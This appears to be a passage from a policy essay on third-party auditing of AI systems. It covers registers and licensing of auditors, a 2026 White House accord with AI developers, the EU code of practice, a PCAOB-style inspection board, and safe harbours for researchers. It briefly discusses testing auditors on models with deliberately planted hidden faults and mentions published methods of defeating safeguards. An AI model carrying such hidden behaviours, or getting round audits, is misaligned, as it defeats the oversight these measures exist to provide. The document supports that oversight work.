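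A register is useful even before anyone agrees on standards, because buyers can see who claims to be an auditor and the state can strike auditors off. But buyers may mistake registration for a mark of quality, as web users did with TRUSTe's seal. If California defines an audit broadly, the ban on unregistered auditors could also apply to a university team or a newspaper that tests the ranking tool from outside.

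### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

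The companies agreed to set up internal controls, give staff authority to deal with risks they find, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public.

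The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies will each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

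On this timetable, a company must hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The timetable sets no end date for the audit, and the companies have not promised to publish the results by any deadline. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

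By 6 December, none of the six companies appeared to have announced an auditor under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI may think they have little left to do, since METR already has a team inside Anthropic and OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors. Nobody has defined "external auditor", so the companies can decide whether such evaluators count. If all six announce an auditor on 31 December, the useful details will be the scope of each contract and whether the auditor can publish without permission.

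Congress has not filled the gap. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft from June. Duball described Congress as deadlocked when the companies signed the accord. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

A federal law could weaken or replace the Illinois audits. Members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, and a new attempt could succeed before the first Illinois audit in 2028. Illinois will let developers comply through federal rules instead, but only if those rules require third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing.

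### Britain starts with the profession, Europe with the evaluation

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the British technology ministry considered several ways to raise the quality of auditors, including certifying individual professionals and accrediting firms. It decided not to start with certification because the methods and technical standards were still immature. An examiner can't certify that somebody audits correctly if experts disagree about what a correct audit is, and a certificate based on current methods could soon be out of date. The ministry chose to set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, with certification or registration to follow.

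This is slower than California's approach but less likely to give unproven auditors an official-looking title. However, a voluntary code does little about the auditors that most need one, because an auditor that wins business by being lenient can decline to sign without losing clients.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, specifies when a developer must bring in an outside auditor but contains little about auditors as a profession. It applies to companies that sign it and make models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These companies must test a model themselves before releasing it and also let independent outside evaluators test it. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, technical experience and adequate security.

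A developer may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception is realistic given how few experts there are, but a developer could make the shortage worse by offering poor terms and then use it to justify skipping the evaluation.

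An Illinois auditor examines whether a company keeps its promises, and an evaluator under the EU code tests the company's model. Neither is required to do the other's work, so together they would cover more than either does alone. The code is voluntary, though, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the AI Act in another way.

### An auditor of auditors

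The Transparency Coalition thinks reputation will help keep AI auditors honest, as it does accounting firms, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen approved the books even though it had a strong reputation to lose. Rather than relying on reputation alone, Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of public companies.

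Accounting firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before they audit a public company. Its inspectors select some of a firm's past audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and other active firms at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. In 2022, *Outsider Oversight* proposed a similar board for AI.

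Back-checkers for AI audits could do what those in Gujarat did. They might choose a fifth of the year's audits at random and rerun some of the tests, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. This would guard against auditors who invent results and those who test honestly but draw conclusions the evidence can't support. It works only if auditors have to keep their files and developers have to keep the version of the model the auditors tested.

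The PCAOB's record shows why such a board is needed and how little it can guarantee. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. This does not mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong, and inspectors deliberately pick some of the riskier audits, but the figure is high after two decades of supervision. Inspected firms have also cheated. KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised its files on some of them. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI board would have to keep its inspection plans secret, just as auditors do with their test questions.

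A bigger difficulty for frontier AI is that a board would have few auditors to inspect. The PCAOB supervises more than a thousand firms, whereas the accord covers six developers, who may use the same two or three auditors. Inspectors would need the same skills as auditors, and too few people have those skills even for the audits. Many inspectors would also come from the firms they inspect. A board makes more sense for hiring tools and similar products, where there could be hundreds of comparable audits a year.

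Accreditation needs no new institution, because bodies such as ANAB and UKAS already approve certifiers. It works best when there is a settled standard for judging an auditor's work. Frontier audits have no such standard, so an accreditor could check a firm's management and conflict-of-interest rules but not whether its audits find dangerous faults.

Testing auditors on models with planted faults could fill part of that gap. Suppose an accreditor gives each applicant ten models, each with one hidden fault, and passes anyone who finds at least eight. An auditor that normally finds 90% of such faults would pass 93% of the time, compared with 38% for one that finds 70% and about 5% for one that finds half. The exam would screen out most of the worst auditors but let through some mediocre ones. Its results would apply mainly to the kinds of fault it included, because auditors' success in *AuditBench*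 depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

**State licensing** would go further than a register by making auditors prove their competence before they work. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews, and suggests accreditation where appropriate. Her arguments are sound, but the rules would benefit firms like hers by increasing demand for formal audits and excluding some competitors. A licence that required years of assurance experience might suit Schellman and shut out METR. Auditors could also face a different set of requirements in each state.

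Some officials may prefer **government testing alone**. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, which private auditors seldom have, and they don't depend on fees. But the government is also a customer for these models, and a new administration can stop the programme.

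Private testing also gives outsiders little assurance. The government and the leading companies agreed on a framework for the reviews in August, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not released it. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter urging Trump to make it public. Officials have good reason to hide test questions about weapons, but much less reason to hide who does the testing, which risks it covers and what happens when a model fails.

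None of these supervisors can make up for poor tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, accepts that outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and can bring different expertise. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes what makes their work difficult. It is notoriously hard to design tests that measure what the assessors intend. Assessors also need to know how people will use or misuse the system in a particular setting. There has to be some agreement about which risks matter and how they arise, and regulators need to design the rules with care. Illinois does more than the accord to establish which risks matter, because it defines catastrophic risk, but it leaves the developer and its auditor to ensure that the tests measure what they should.

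For the next few years, the most practical approach is probably to combine a public register, compulsory disclosure of the auditor's other business with the client, and re-examination of a few randomly chosen audits by a government institute or regulator. These measures don't depend on settled technical standards, and the results would provide evidence for stricter licensing later.

### Should an audit protect the company?

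Legal protection might persuade more companies to have their systems audited. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 30% chance that its ranking tool is seriously biased, and lawsuits would cost it $5 million if the bias became public. Without an audit, outsiders would discover such a bias one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $150,000. If the vendor publishes an audit that is certain to find any bias, the expected loss rises to 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million, so its lawyers will advise against the audit.

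Now suppose the law waives liability for faults that a company finds through an audit, discloses and promptly fixes. If the repair costs $200,000 and the audit $50,000, the expected cost of auditing is 0.3 × $200,000 + $50,000, or $110,000. The audit is then the cheaper option. Applicants benefit too, because the vendor fixes a bias that would otherwise probably have remained.

A broad protection would hurt people the tool has already harmed. A woman it wrongly rejected last year would lose her claim because the vendor later behaved well. Broad protection would also make lenient auditors more attractive, since a company could buy immunity along with the certificate. This was a central objection to an early version of SB 813 in 2025, which would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified their model. According to the Transparency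 Coalition, the enacted version covers standards and procedures for IVOs.

A narrower protection, for companies that find and fix their own faults, can keep most of the benefit. It rewards thorough auditors, whereas protecting companies for passing an audit rewards lenient ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, normally discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules, and private victims can still sue. The waiver excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 also gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through testing, such as red-teaming.

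### Protecting people who test without permission

Companies may punish outside researchers for examining their systems. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect political advertisements, saying it was protecting users' privacy. In 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts.

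American law only partly protects these testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. A company can also end a study by closing the tester's account.

Companies have real reasons for caution. A researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon behaves much like a criminal doing the same, and the company may not be able to tell them apart until it is too late. Tests can expose other users' data, and anyone can use a published method of defeating a safeguard until the company fixes the safeguard. Rules against misuse would also be much harder to enforce if every suspended user could claim to be a researcher.

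Conditions can separate most of these cases. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who examine their models after release and publish the findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days, which gives the developer time to fix a fault without letting it suppress the findings. The promise doesn't protect someone who tests the ranking tool, because the code covers only general-purpose models.
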